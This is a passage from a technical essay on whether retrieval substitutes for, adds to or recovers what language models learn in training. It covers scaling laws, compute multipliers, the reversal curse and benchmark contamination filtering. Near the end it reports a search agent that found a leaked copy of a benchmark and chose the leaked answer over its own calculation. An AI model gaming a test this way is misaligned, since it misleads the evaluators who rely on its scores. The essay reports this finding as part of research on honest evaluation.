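The rate is below 1 for models with very little training and rises above 1 at about 5 training tokens per parameter, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 6.4. An earlier version of the paper put the threshold at 4.14. The rates for individual benchmarks vary enormously:

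| Benchmark | σ at 1 training token per parameter | σ at 10 | σ at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.23 | 2.72 | 13.63 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.06 | 9.14 | 11.20 |
| ARC Easy | 0.38 | 27.83 | 64.40 |
| SciQ | 0.20 | 11.69 | 78.62 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.32 | 6.05 | −10.49 |
| StrategyQA | 7.89 | 0.95 | 105.40 |
| CommonsenseQA | 678 | 1,217 | 1,951 |

As a model becomes better trained, retrieval reduces perplexity by less, but each retrieved token replaces more training because the value of further training falls even faster. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted β is only 0.087, so halving the part of the perplexity that depends on training data would take about 2,900 times more data. On Natural Questions, with a β of 0.35, it would take about seven times more. Even a slight improvement from retrieval on CommonsenseQA is therefore equivalent to a very large amount of training. A high σ can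 mean that the corpus is very useful or that more training would barely help.

The threshold is also measured in tokens, not computation. The embedding model in these experiments has 8 billion parameters, more than any of the readers. By the usual rule of thumb, embedding a token takes about 2.7 times as much computation as training the 1B model on it, which the Natural Questions rate of 2.72 at 10 training tokens per parameter would barely offset. Embedding the largest corpus took nearly 12 times as much computation as the longest training run for the 30M model, and about a quarter as much for the 3B model. A smaller embedding model would need less computation, and several readers can share one index.

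Longer prompts require more computation. Singh and colleagues estimate that a million questions would add about 2% to the computation used in the 1B model's longest training run. At that rate, about 50 million questions would double it. Emadi warns against using the exchange rate to choose the cheapest complete system, since the experiment did not optimise for that.

Almost every model in use is far past the threshold. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. If the trend continued that far, a retrieved token would be worth many training tokens for any current model, which would support the replacement view. But the experiments stop at 150 tokens per parameter, and the rates are already erratic at 100.

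### How far the experiment reaches

The largest reader has 3 billion parameters, and none was trained further to become a chat model. To test how well the law applies to other sizes, the researchers left out one size at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The average error was 5.3% for the 3B model and 33.4% for the 30M model. This is some reason to trust the law slightly above its range, but current models are hundreds of times larger. The larger models also searched larger corpora, up to 20 billion tokens for the two largest compared with up to 0.6 billion for the 30M model, so separating the effects of model size and corpus size depends partly on the assumed formula.

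All the main results come from a single retriever without a reranker. The retriever often found text on the right topic that lacked the answer. When it found a clear date or number, the effect could be large. A model asked when anyone was last on the moon answered "200 years ago" without retrieval and 1972 after reading passages about the Apollo programme. In a side test on SimpleQA, the researchers added the right answer to the search query. This improved the passages and increased the gains from retrieval, with a larger increase for larger models. A better retriever might therefore strengthen the pattern they found for accuracy.

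The most serious gap is that the tests don't show whether larger models would also gain more when they have to write the answer themselves. The evidence for the reversal comes from six multiple-choice benchmarks, because exact-match scores on Natural Questions and SimpleQA hardly changed across the models. For those two tests of factual recall, the law describes only the probability of the right answer.

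### Readers that could not use the corpus

In the trillion-token experiment by Shao and colleagues, retrieval consistently improved the MMLU and MedQA scores of OLMo models, which have at most 7 billion parameters. Pythia models stayed near random guessing on both exams, even at 12 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference. Shao and colleagues conjecture that OLMo could use the retrieved passages because it was trained for longer on better text.

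Pythia 12B was trained on 25 tokens per parameter, well above the threshold of 5. A corpus can therefore substitute well for training, as measured by perplexity, and still not help a model pass an exam. The comparison is not controlled, because the two model families differ in data and design as well as in the amount of training. A model at chance level may also have trouble with the multiple-choice format, in which case its score would not show any benefit from the passages.

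Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, reports a more severe failure. When the chat model Qwen2.5 7B was given passages that included one with the answer, it correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed without help. It also got wrong 41.6% of the questions it had answered correctly without help. Smaller models did worse, and the smallest, with 360 million parameters, answered none of the questions it had failed.

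These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The passage treated as perfect only had to contain the words of the answer. Pandey found such a passage for 756 of 1,000 questions in a corpus with about 2% of English Wikipedia, whereas the best retriever placed one in its top 20 for only 22.9% of questions. Many of the matches were probably accidental, such as a page that mentions the right year in connection with something else. The scoring also required exact wording, and the models ran in a compressed form. In *Deep Ignorance*, models of almost the same size answered well from passages that contained the facts they needed.

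### Training on the documents and searching them too

If training and retrieval supply the same thing, a model that has learned a set of documents should gain nothing from searching them. Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, tested this with 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in total, and 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. Training Llama 3 8B directly on the documents slightly lowered its accuracy, from 39.49% to 38.15%. The researchers suggest that a model needs to be trained on a fact in many different forms to learn it, and that these documents state most facts only once.

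Their method, EntiGraph, produces the missing variety. A language model lists the people, things and ideas in each document, then writes new text about how two or three of them are related according to that document. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens, about 350 times the length of the originals, and the researchers continued training Llama 3 8B on them. They then tested the model with and without retrieval from the original documents.

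| Llama 3 8B | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Retrieval gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 39.49% | 60.35% | 20.86 points |
| After the extra training | 56.22% | 62.60% | 6.38 points |

The trained model with retrieval has the best score, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of knowledge complement each other. They also overlap heavily. In the table, training added 16.73 points without retrieval but only 2.25 with it. If the two gains had been independent, the combined score would have been about 77%. Roughly seven-eighths of what the model learned was therefore redundant once it could search.

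Weak search did not hold the scores down. For 99.63% of the questions, the eight retrieved passages included one from the right article, although that passage may not always have contained the answer. GPT-4 scored 86.09% when given the whole article, so the model could have made much better use of the text, and this training achieved little of that improvement.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found a larger combined benefit. They trained on rewritten documents together with synthetic questions, whose answers include a short explanation. They tested two 8B models on the same stories, on medical records and on financial reports. The scores with retrieval are:

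| Benchmark | Reader | Before the extra training | After it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (stories and articles) | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 69.7% | 4.4 |
| QuALITY | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 73.6% | 4.4 |
| LongHealth (medical) | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 80.3% | 10.3 |
| LongHealth | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 8.6 |
| FinanceBench (financial) | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 54.3% | 6.3 |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 60.2% | 1.4 |

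The average improvement is 5.9 points. FinanceBench has only 150 questions, so its last difference amounts to about two answers.

The synthetic questions seem to teach a skill as well as facts. When Han and colleagues trained a model on rewritten QuALITY stories together with questions about the medical records, it answered questions about the stories better than when trained on the rewritten stories alone. The medical questions contain no facts about the stories, so they must have taught the model something about answering from what it knows. This is good evidence that training prepares a model to use information, though the test did not involve retrieval.

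In the same work, Han and colleagues estimate how much synthetic training text a model would need to match retrieval on QuALITY, and this too depends on the model. Qwen3 14B would need 102 tokens for every token in the original documents, while Qwen3 1.7B would need 813. The estimates are extrapolated from curves fitted to shorter training runs, but an eightfold difference within one model family is hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio.

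### The reply from the replacement side

Those who see retrieval as a replacement can argue that a model needs only a little training to use retrieved passages. Shao and colleagues infer that models learn early in training to extract a simple fact from a passage, because Pythia kept pace with OLMo on TriviaQA and Natural Questions once both had a corpus. On this view, a corpus could then replace most of the later training that goes into storing facts. Shao and colleagues do not extend their inference to MMLU and MedQA.

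The EntiGraph results also support this side more than the word "complementary" suggests, because retrieval made most of the extra training redundant. Retrieval also took much less compute. Han and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive run took 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, including generating the synthetic text. Embedding the original QuALITY documents once with their 8B embedding model would take about one five-thousandth of that. However, training alone beat retrieval alone in five of their six comparisons, so someone who asks enough questions about a small, stable set of documents might still prefer training.

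Another reply is that ordinary pre-training is a poor guide to how much training a reader needs, since much of it goes into memorising. Co-LMLM, which Feldman and colleagues trained from the start to look facts up, is a direct test of this. With 360 million parameters, it predicted articles from Simple English Wikipedia better than SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size trained on 40 times more text. The test favoured Co-LMLM, because its database comes from the full English Wikipedia, which covers most of the same facts, and because SmolLM2 had learned from a broader mix of text. Co-LMLM also needed 90 billion training tokens, or 250 per parameter, 50 times the threshold that Singh and colleagues found.

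## Why retrieving text a model was trained on still helps

The arguments for replacement and for addition fit best when the corpus contains something the model never learned. On the recovery view, the model may already have trained on the passage that helps it. Pre-training covers most of its text about once and leaves only part of the content in a form the model can use. Searching the same text at answering time recovers some of the rest, so the gain from retrieval is a rough measure of what the model failed to learn from it.

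### Training on a corpus and then searching it

Fang, Voice and colleagues trained five language models and then let them search the datasets they had been trained on (*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026). The datasets hold about 1.2 trillion tokens of filtered web pages, scientific papers, forum posts, mathematics and Wikipedia articles. The models have 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, and each was trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. For every question, the system ran an exact search, and a small reranker reordered the top 100 results.

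The largest model's training covered Wikipedia more than three times and most of the web pages once. Retrieval from the same collections still raised its MMLU score from 76.3% to 81.9%.

To express such gains as compute multipliers, the researchers fitted a curve to the five scores without retrieval:

y = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + exp(−0.7968 · (log₁₀ x − log₁₀(2.48 × 10²²)))),

where y is the accuracy on MMLU and x is the training compute in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. The curve starts at 25%, the score for random guessing, and levels off at 94.07%, which they take as the highest achievable score. Solving for x gives the compute at which a model without retrieval should reach a given accuracy:

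log₁₀ x = log₁₀(2.48 × 10²²) + ln((y − 0.25) / (0.9407 − y)) / 0.7968.

The 23.3-billion-parameter model used 7.04 × 10²² FLOPs, and retrieval raised its score from 66.2% to 74.1%. For y = 0.741, the fraction is 2.459 and its natural logarithm is 0.900. Dividing by 0.7968 gives 1.129, so x is 10^1.129 (about 13.5) times 2.48 × 10²², or 3.34 × 10²³ FLOPs. This is 4.74 times what the model used.

The last column of the table is recalculated from the published scores. It is the ratio between the two amounts of compute that correspond on the curve to a model's scores with and without retrieval.

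| Parameters | Training FLOPs | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Published multiplier | Multiplier with both scores on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4B | 5.64 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.28 | 7.8 |
| 12.6B | 1.90 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.17 | 4.9 |
| 23.3B | 7.04 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.74 | 4.3 |
| 36.8B | 1.74 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.23 | 4.0 |
| 77.8B | 7.34 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.88 | 4.0 |

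The basic result does not depend on the curve. With retrieval, each of the four smaller models beat the next larger model without it, even though the larger model was trained with 2.5 to 4.2 times as much compute. The margin was only 0.4 points in the smallest pair.

### What the falling multiplier means

The published multiplier falls from 7.17 to 2.88 as the models grow, so retrieval replaces a smaller multiple of training in the largest model. That decline doesn't show that retrieval will soon stop helping. The gain shrinks from 11.9 to 5.5 points, but the room for improvement shrinks faster, so retrieval closes 31% of the gap to the curve's ceiling for the largest model, compared with 26% for the smallest. A multiplier of 2.88 on the largest budget also saves over 50 times more compute than 5.28 on the smallest.

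Some of the fall arises because the curve doesn't fit every model's score exactly. The largest model scored 76.3% without retrieval, while the curve predicts 77.7% for its budget, so by the same method its multiplier would be 0.73 even with no retrieval. The 12.6B model scored above the curve, and its multiplier without retrieval would be 1.46. Placing both scores on the curve removes this effect, and the multiplier then falls from 7.8 to about 4 and levels off. The rise between the two smallest models also disappears. Fang and colleagues took that rise as a sign that retrieval helps more when the base model is better, but it may only reflect where the two models' scores happen to lie relative to the curve.

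Both versions are uncertain at the top of the range, because no model in the experiment reached 81.9% without retrieval and the last multiplier comes from extrapolating the curve. Extrapolating further, to models trained with far more compute, would be guesswork.

One result suggests that retrieval still helps heavily trained models. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on far more tokens per parameter, improved from 71.6% to 77.7% on MMLU with retrieval and a reranker. Fang and colleagues convert this into a compute multiplier of 3.56, but they use a curve from models with a different training recipe. Llama's training data probably overlaps with the corpus, though this is unconfirmed.

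### Costs the multiplier omits

The multiplier includes only the compute used to train the reader. Embedding 1.2 trillion tokens with the 0.6-billion-parameter retriever takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs by the usual rule of thumb. That is a quarter of the compute for the smallest training run and 0.2% of the compute for the largest. Including it would lower the smallest model's multiplier from 5.28 to 4.2 and hardly change the largest model's.

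With retrieval, the system must compare each question with every passage in the index, run the reranker 100 times and process a longer prompt. If the candidates average 500 tokens, the reranking alone takes as much computation as the 6.4B model needs to process about 4,700 tokens, many times the length of an exam question. The text must also be kept in storage, which Singh and colleagues estimate takes up to 80 gigabytes for a corpus of 20 billion tokens. At that rate, the corpus here would take nearly 5 terabytes.

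The multiplier also leaves out the inference compute saved by not using a larger model. With a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of model size. A model trained with 4.74 times the compute would therefore have about 2.2 times as many parameters and need about 2.2 times as much compute for each token it processes or generates.

### How much of the gain needs new text

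Much of the full corpus was not in the smaller models' training data. The 6.4B model trained on 147 billion tokens, at most an eighth of the corpus. Fang and colleagues therefore reconstructed the exact text from that model's training run and retrieved only from it. The model scored 58.6% on MMLU, compared with 48.7% without retrieval and 60.6% with retrieval from the full corpus. Retrieving text the model had already trained on thus provided 9.9 of the 11.9 points gained with the full corpus.

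A random sample of the same size gave 59.0%. Going by the training proportions, the model had not seen most of that sample, so new text added only 0.4 points more than old text at the same corpus size. For the larger models, the researchers used only random samples, which overlap more with the training text as the training runs grow. The MMLU scores stayed close to those with the full corpus, even when the researchers removed documents that shared long strings of words with the test questions.

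The results on the other two benchmarks are less clear. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 6.4B model scored 26.8% with the exact training text and 32.0% with the random sample. Fang and colleagues suggest that chance or leaked test material may explain the difference. SimpleQA depends heavily on Wikipedia, and the two smallest models had trained on only part of it. Limiting the corpus to the amount of text seen in training therefore removed articles needed to answer some of the questions.

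Singh and colleagues, who fitted the scaling law with a retrieval term, made a similar comparison with models of 728 million to 3 billion parameters. They divide the retrieval gain into two parts. The access benefit is the improvement from retrieving text in the model's own training data. The novelty premium is the further improvement from retrieving text they had kept out of training, drawn from the same web collection. The access benefit accounted for 72% to 92% of the total gain, depending on the model. The novelty premium was largest for lightly trained models and generally approached zero as training tokens per parameter increased.

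They measure the perplexity of the right answer, which can change differently from accuracy, as their own results on model size show. However, the MMLU accuracies from Fang and colleagues agree with the split.

A document counts as "novel" here if the model wasn't trained on it, though it may contain no new facts. A web page about the moon landings that was left out of training mostly repeats what other pages state. As a model trains on more of the web, another page from the same collection is less likely to add anything, which could explain why the extra gain from novel documents shrinks. The experiment doesn't apply to a company's internal records or to events after training, where almost the entire gain would come from novelty.

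Singh and colleagues suggest that developers divide their text into one part for training and another for searching, but their result on reusing training text is a reason to use all of it for both. If searching text the model was trained on preserves most of the gain, holding some back from training adds little.

### Which answers retrieval changes

Fang and colleagues found an average multiplier of 6.2 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) but only 2.5 in the humanities. This suggests that retrieval does more than restore forgotten facts, which we would expect to help most in subjects that depend on recall. The average was 3.5 in the social sciences and 9.3 in MMLU's "other" category, which includes medicine and business.

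Converting the gains into compute exaggerates some of these differences. With the smallest model, retrieval added 12.5 points in STEM and 11.4 in the social sciences, but the compute multipliers were 6.8 and 3.4. Social science scores rise faster with training, so each point takes less compute to gain. Retrieval added only 7.4 points in the humanities, so the lower multiplier there also reflects a smaller benefit.

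The 6.4B model's ten largest gains include medical genetics, world religions, philosophy, international law and two levels of physics, so the gains in individual subjects do not divide neatly between recall and reasoning. Many of these subjects have only 100 to 200 questions, so their exact order means little. On such a short test, a few well-matched documents can make a large difference. In high-school physics, retrieval from the full corpus added 16.9 points, but retrieval from the smaller sample added only 5.7.

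The researchers also found that replacing the 6.4B model with the 12.6B model changed 39.7% of the MMLU answers, while adding retrieval to the 6.4B model changed 28.1%. They infer that when retrieval doesn't help, the model has usually ignored the passages and has less often been misled by them.

Using the larger model raised accuracy by 11.5 points, and adding retrieval raised it by 11.9. Retrieval changed far fewer answers, so a larger share of its changes must have been useful. A weak model also guesses on many questions, and a separately trained model will guess differently, so some answers change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The smaller number of changes with retrieval is better evidence that it leaves most guesses alone than that it has a weaker effect.

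### Limited room in the weights

One explanation for these results is that the weights can't hold everything in the training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity by training small models on random data. Such data has no patterns to learn, so a model must have memorised whatever it predicts correctly. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this figure alongside the older estimate of 2 bits per parameter, which was based on invented facts.

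A model that can store 3.6 bits per parameter and is trained on 20 tokens per parameter has 0.18 bits of storage for each training token. Even a good language model needs a few bits per token to encode web text exactly, so the weights can preserve only a small part of the wording, whereas retrieval puts the full text of a passage in the prompt.

Facts take up much less room than wording, though. By the estimate given earlier, a 7B model could hold nearly 2 billion simple facts, more than enough for an exam. Capacity could still matter. *Cram Less to Fit More* (2026) shows that when the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model recalls fewer facts than its capacity allows. The loss is worse when some facts appear much more often than others, as they do on the web.

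*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured how well 16 models recall scholarly references. Recall quality followed an S-shaped curve in a combination of model size and how often the topic appears in training data, both on logarithmic scales. This curve accounts for about 60% of the variation. Increasing model size improved recall mainly on rarely cited topics, because recall on common ones was already good. This agrees with the shrinking gain in points that Fang and colleagues observed, since larger models recall more facts without retrieval.

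### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

Limited capacity is a poor explanation for failures in the strongest models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated what a model has stored from what it can recall. To test storage, they gave each model the roughly 100 words of the article leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text. The answer to two of them was whichever of the fact's two items comes second in the article, and the answer to the other two was the item that comes first.

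GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of 2025, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when they answered without reasoning first. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts missing from storage fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while failures to recall stored facts became more common.

The definitions widen the gap somewhat, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tests, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. The comparison between common and rare facts is stronger evidence, because the same definitions apply to both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed articles and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed articles and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed.

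The text in the storage test only recreated the setting in which the fact had appeared during training, without containing the answer. A retrieved passage can do the same, so it might sometimes help even when it doesn't state the answer.

The order of the question also matters. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on statements about invented celebrities, for instance that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. When the prompt began with the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Calderon and colleagues found a milder form of this in current models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. The reversed questions were no harder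 in multiple-choice form, so the model could still recognise the link.

### Latent learning

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that the reversal curse belongs to a wider class of failures, in which a model learns to use information for the task in which it appears during training but often can't apply it to a different task. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments in which rats with no interest in food or water explored a maze and later, when hungry or thirsty, went straight to the right place.

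In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers on 20,000 statements relating 1,000 invented entities, and on the reversed form of all but 200 of those statements. The models could answer questions in the trained direction and could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, but they scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals without the statement in the prompt. In another experiment, the models learned codebooks that match input symbols to output symbols. They could recite an entire codebook, but could not encode a message with symbols they had never practised encoding from that codebook.

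For both tests, the researchers then added retrieval that always supplied at least one relevant training document along with irrelevant ones. Performance on both rose from near zero to a high level, even though the models had already trained on these documents. A model that retrieves "Plato taught Aristotle" only has to reverse a sentence in its context, which it can do. The search also works in both directions, because the question and the statement share the same words either way.

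Neither training the ordinary model on more tokens per step nor retrieving irrelevant documents improved results, which helps to rule out simpler causes. But the model with retrieval solved only about 12% of the reversals when the training data contained no documents that showed a statement and its reversal together. Models have to learn how to use a passage, as the complementary view would predict.

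These are toy models with guaranteed retrieval, and the benefit was much smaller on a more natural set of statements about categories and their properties. Still, this is the most direct demonstration that a model can benefit from retrieving text it has already learned. Exam questions resemble the task in this experiment. For example, a textbook states a law of physics in general terms, and an exam asks what happens to a particular falling object. This similarity could help explain why retrieval works well in STEM, although Fang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

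### Passages as extra processing

Fang and colleagues suggest that the STEM result may also occur because a longer prompt gives the model more computation before it answers, regardless of what the passages contain. Google Research's *Thinking to recall* reports a similar effect for text that a model writes itself. Reasoning before the answer helped models recall simple facts that require no reasoning, partly because the extra tokens gave them more computation and partly because generating related facts made the right one easier to recall.

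Extra computation alone is currently the weakest of the explanations. If it were the main cause, irrelevant passages would help about as much as relevant ones, and in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues they did not. No one has yet run the direct test, which would be to give the models in the same-data experiment random passages of equal length. The effect of related facts is more plausible, but it is hard to separate from the recall problem because a passage on the right topic also provides a cue for recall.

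### What would happen if training improved

If capacity is the main limit, better training can increase what a model stores only up to what its weights can hold. *Cram Less to Fit More* proposes selecting training data so that the model sees fewer facts, with more even frequencies. Retrieval should then help less with the selected facts but remain just as necessary for those left out. Only adding parameters would reduce the gain from retrieval for all facts.

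If retrieval helps because models struggle to recall what they learned, training that presents each fact in more forms should remove much of the gain. The EntiGraph rewriting method removed more than two-thirds of the gain on a small set of documents. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. This greatly improved performance on questions that reverse the order in which the text states a fact.

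However, such remedies may work only for the forms they cover. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words, which made them much better at reversals. When the training never hid the first name in a statement, accuracy on reversals fell to 0%. The models' internal states also suggest that they stored the two directions as separate entries rather than as a single fact. On this evidence, a developer has to anticipate each kind of question and train the model for it, which may also use some of the model's capacity. Retrieval defers that work until a question is asked, so it should keep its advantage on questions that nobody planned for.

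If retrieved passages help mainly by giving the model extra processing, reasoning before answering would also help, but better storage of facts would not. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had stored but couldn't recall directly. Retrieval still raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 6.1 points when the model was already writing out its reasoning.

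Training methods seem to have room to improve. *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute* (Kim et al., 2026) reports a 9% improvement on standard benchmarks from simple changes to how models are trained on a fixed amount of text, including combining several models into an ensemble. A student model one-eighth the size of the ensemble kept 83% of its benefit. Repeating the same-data experiment with such a student would help separate the explanations. If the student gained much less from retrieval than an ordinary model of the same size, capacity could not have been the only limit.

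## How much of the gain comes from leaked test questions

Besides giving the reader knowledge it can apply, as in the explanations so far, a retrieved passage may contain the test question itself, with its answer. Most benchmarks are public, and their questions turn up in dataset repositories, quiz sites, forums and research papers. A web-scale corpus is likely to include some of these pages, and a good retriever will rank them near the top. The reader then only has to copy the answer, which raises its score without making it any better at unpublished questions.

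Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of MATH-500 in the open datasets they used for both training and retrieval. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a similar rate on the live web, where 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions were flagged as leaked. A question was flagged if the snippets in its search results contained over 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the right answer. The rate was 18.1% in STEM subjects and 10.3% in the humanities. In the same-data experiment, retrieval also helped more in STEM than in the humanities, so leaks could explain part of that difference. Fang and colleagues report the effect of filtering only for MMLU as a whole, so their results can't show whether they do.

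### Two ways to detect a copy

Removing leaked text is called decontamination. The usual methods compare n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. An overlap filter removes any text that shares a single n-gram with a test question. A Jaccard filter compares the set A of n-grams in the question with the set B of n-grams in the text:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

J is the number of n-grams found in both, divided by the number found in either. The filter removes the text only if J is above a chosen threshold.

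The invented question "Which planet in the solar system has the most moons?" has ten words and therefore eight three-word sequences. The table shows what each filter would do with five texts, using three-word sequences and a Jaccard threshold of 0.7.

| Text in the corpus | Shared sequences | J | Overlap filter | Jaccard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question, followed by "Answer: Saturn" | 8 | 0.80 | Removes | Removes |
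| The question somewhere in a 256-word passage | 8 | 0.03 | Removes | Keeps |
| "Saturn is the planet in the solar system with the largest number of moons" | 3 | 0.18 | Removes | Keeps |
| "Name the world orbiting our Sun with more natural satellites than any other: Saturn" | 0 | 0 | Keeps | Keeps |
| "Welcher Planet im Sonnensystem hat die meisten Monde? Saturn" | 0 | 0 | Keeps | Keeps |

The overlap filter deletes an ordinary sentence about Saturn. The Jaccard filter keeps that sentence, but it also keeps an exact copy of the question when the copy is inside a long passage, because the rest of the passage makes the denominator large. The paraphrase and the German translation pass both filters, yet an embedding-based retriever can still find them, often across languages.

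Researchers use longer sequences in practice, because unrelated texts often share three words in a row. Lyu and colleagues removed a paragraph from CompactDS if its 13-word sequences had a Jaccard similarity above 0.7 with those of any test question. The solved problem about Sirius that their search found had passed this filter, even though it was almost identical to the exam question. Filtering by paragraph can also delete a question but leave the solution below it.

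Fang and colleagues dropped a whole document if it shared 16 consecutive tokens with an MMLU question or 26 with a MATH-500 problem. They found from examples that matching on shorter sequences removed too much. For MassiveDS, Shao and colleagues started from the RETRO team's Jaccard filter, with a threshold of 0.8. It missed some nearly identical documents, so they added a rule against any shared sequence of 32 words.

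Comparing embeddings would catch more paraphrases, but it would also flag ordinary relevant passages, because the retriever selects texts that are similar to the question. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that texts retrieved from a filtered corpus shared no long sequences with the test questions, but many had embeddings similar to those of the questions. They treat the similar embeddings as a sign that retrieval is working, but some of the texts could still be reworded copies of the questions.

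### Scores before and after filtering

Filtering had a large effect on live web search. Lyu and colleagues gave text from Google results to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with and without a filter that removed every paragraph sharing a 13-word sequence with the question. The filtered version also blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmark datasets.

| Benchmark | Without retrieval | Unfiltered search | Filtered search | Gain before filtering | Gain after filtering |
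|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 4.2 points | 1.6 points |
| MMLU Pro | 39.8% | 46.4% | 42.8% | 6.6 points | 3.0 points |
| GPQA | 29.9% | 33.3% | 31.9% | 3.4 points | 2.0 points |

The filter removed 62% of the retrieval gain on MMLU, 55% on MMLU Pro and 41% on GPQA, although the GPQA difference is only about six questions. The paper describes the effect as a drop of up to 3.6%, which is small compared with scores of 40% to 70%. Some of the loss may come from removing useful pages that shared a phrase with the question, such as the textbook it was based on. Reworded copies would have the opposite effect, because the filter would miss them and leave some leakage in the filtered score.

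Lyu and colleagues filtered eight of the sources that make up CompactDS and compared scores before and after. Scores fell slightly on MMLU and MMLU Pro, but rose slightly on GPQA and considerably on MATH. If copied solutions had produced the gain on MATH, removing them should have lowered the score. The researchers suspect it rose because passages that repeat the question's wording disrupt the model's step-by-step reasoning.

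CompactDS was filtered more leniently than the live search results. It scored 53.1% on MMLU Pro, 10.3 points above filtered search and 6.7 points above unfiltered search. The stricter filter on the search results therefore explains at most about a third of the 10.3-point gap. Leaks that survived in CompactDS could explain more of it.

In the same-data experiment, filtering barely affected MMLU. Fang and colleagues saw signs of more serious contamination on MATH-500, but retrieval still clearly improved results there after filtering.

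Shao and colleagues compared three levels of filtering with Llama 2 7B: none, their standard filter, and an aggressive one that removed any document sharing eight consecutive words with the target text. In language modelling, where the model predicts the next words of a document, retrieval helped most without a filter and less with each stricter one, though it still helped with the aggressive filter. We would expect this decline if the corpus holds copies of the test documents, since a copy supplies the next words directly.

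Filtering made little difference on Natural Questions, lowering scores somewhat when the corpus was small and raising them at the largest size. Shao and colleagues think MassiveDS contains fewer copies of these questions. A large effect of filtering on language modelling is therefore weak evidence of how much leakage there is in question answering.

### When the passage is supposed to contain the answer

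When a question asks only for a fact, a useful passage states that fact. Filtering out every passage that contains the answer would therefore bring h in the accounting formula, the share of questions with a useful passage, close to zero. For this reason, Fang and colleagues did not filter for SimpleQA. Likewise, removing the Wikipedia articles behind Natural Questions would remove the material a system is meant to find.

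It makes more sense to remove copies of the test item, with the question and answer together, and keep pages that state the fact independently. This rule is hard to apply when a benchmark's questions come from particular documents. PubMedQA consists of yes, no or maybe questions based on the abstracts of medical papers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA for Valyu, a commercial research system that seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, but no leakage on the MedQA exam questions. However, the standard PubMedQA task supplies the abstract along with the question. Finding that abstract unaided could equally count as successful retrieval, depending on whether the test is meant to measure search or medical reasoning.

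### Agents that find the answers online

A fixed corpus can be filtered once, but the web changes, and an agent that writes its own queries may reach pages that nobody checked. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, examined the logs of three search agents from the company Perplexity. The agents retrieved Hugging Face copies of the test for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA. In one case, an agent compared its own calculation with the leaked answer and chose the leaked answer.

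Agents scored higher on the leaked HLE questions than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Because 3.4% of questions were affected, this lowers the total HLE score by about half a point at most, while search roughly tripled the strongest agent's score.

Hugging Face is only one place where answers appear. When the researchers limited search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell further below their level with normal search, but stayed well above their level without search. Some of the excluded pages may have been copies or discussions of the test, and others may have been useful for legitimate reasons. GPQA scores barely changed under any of these conditions.

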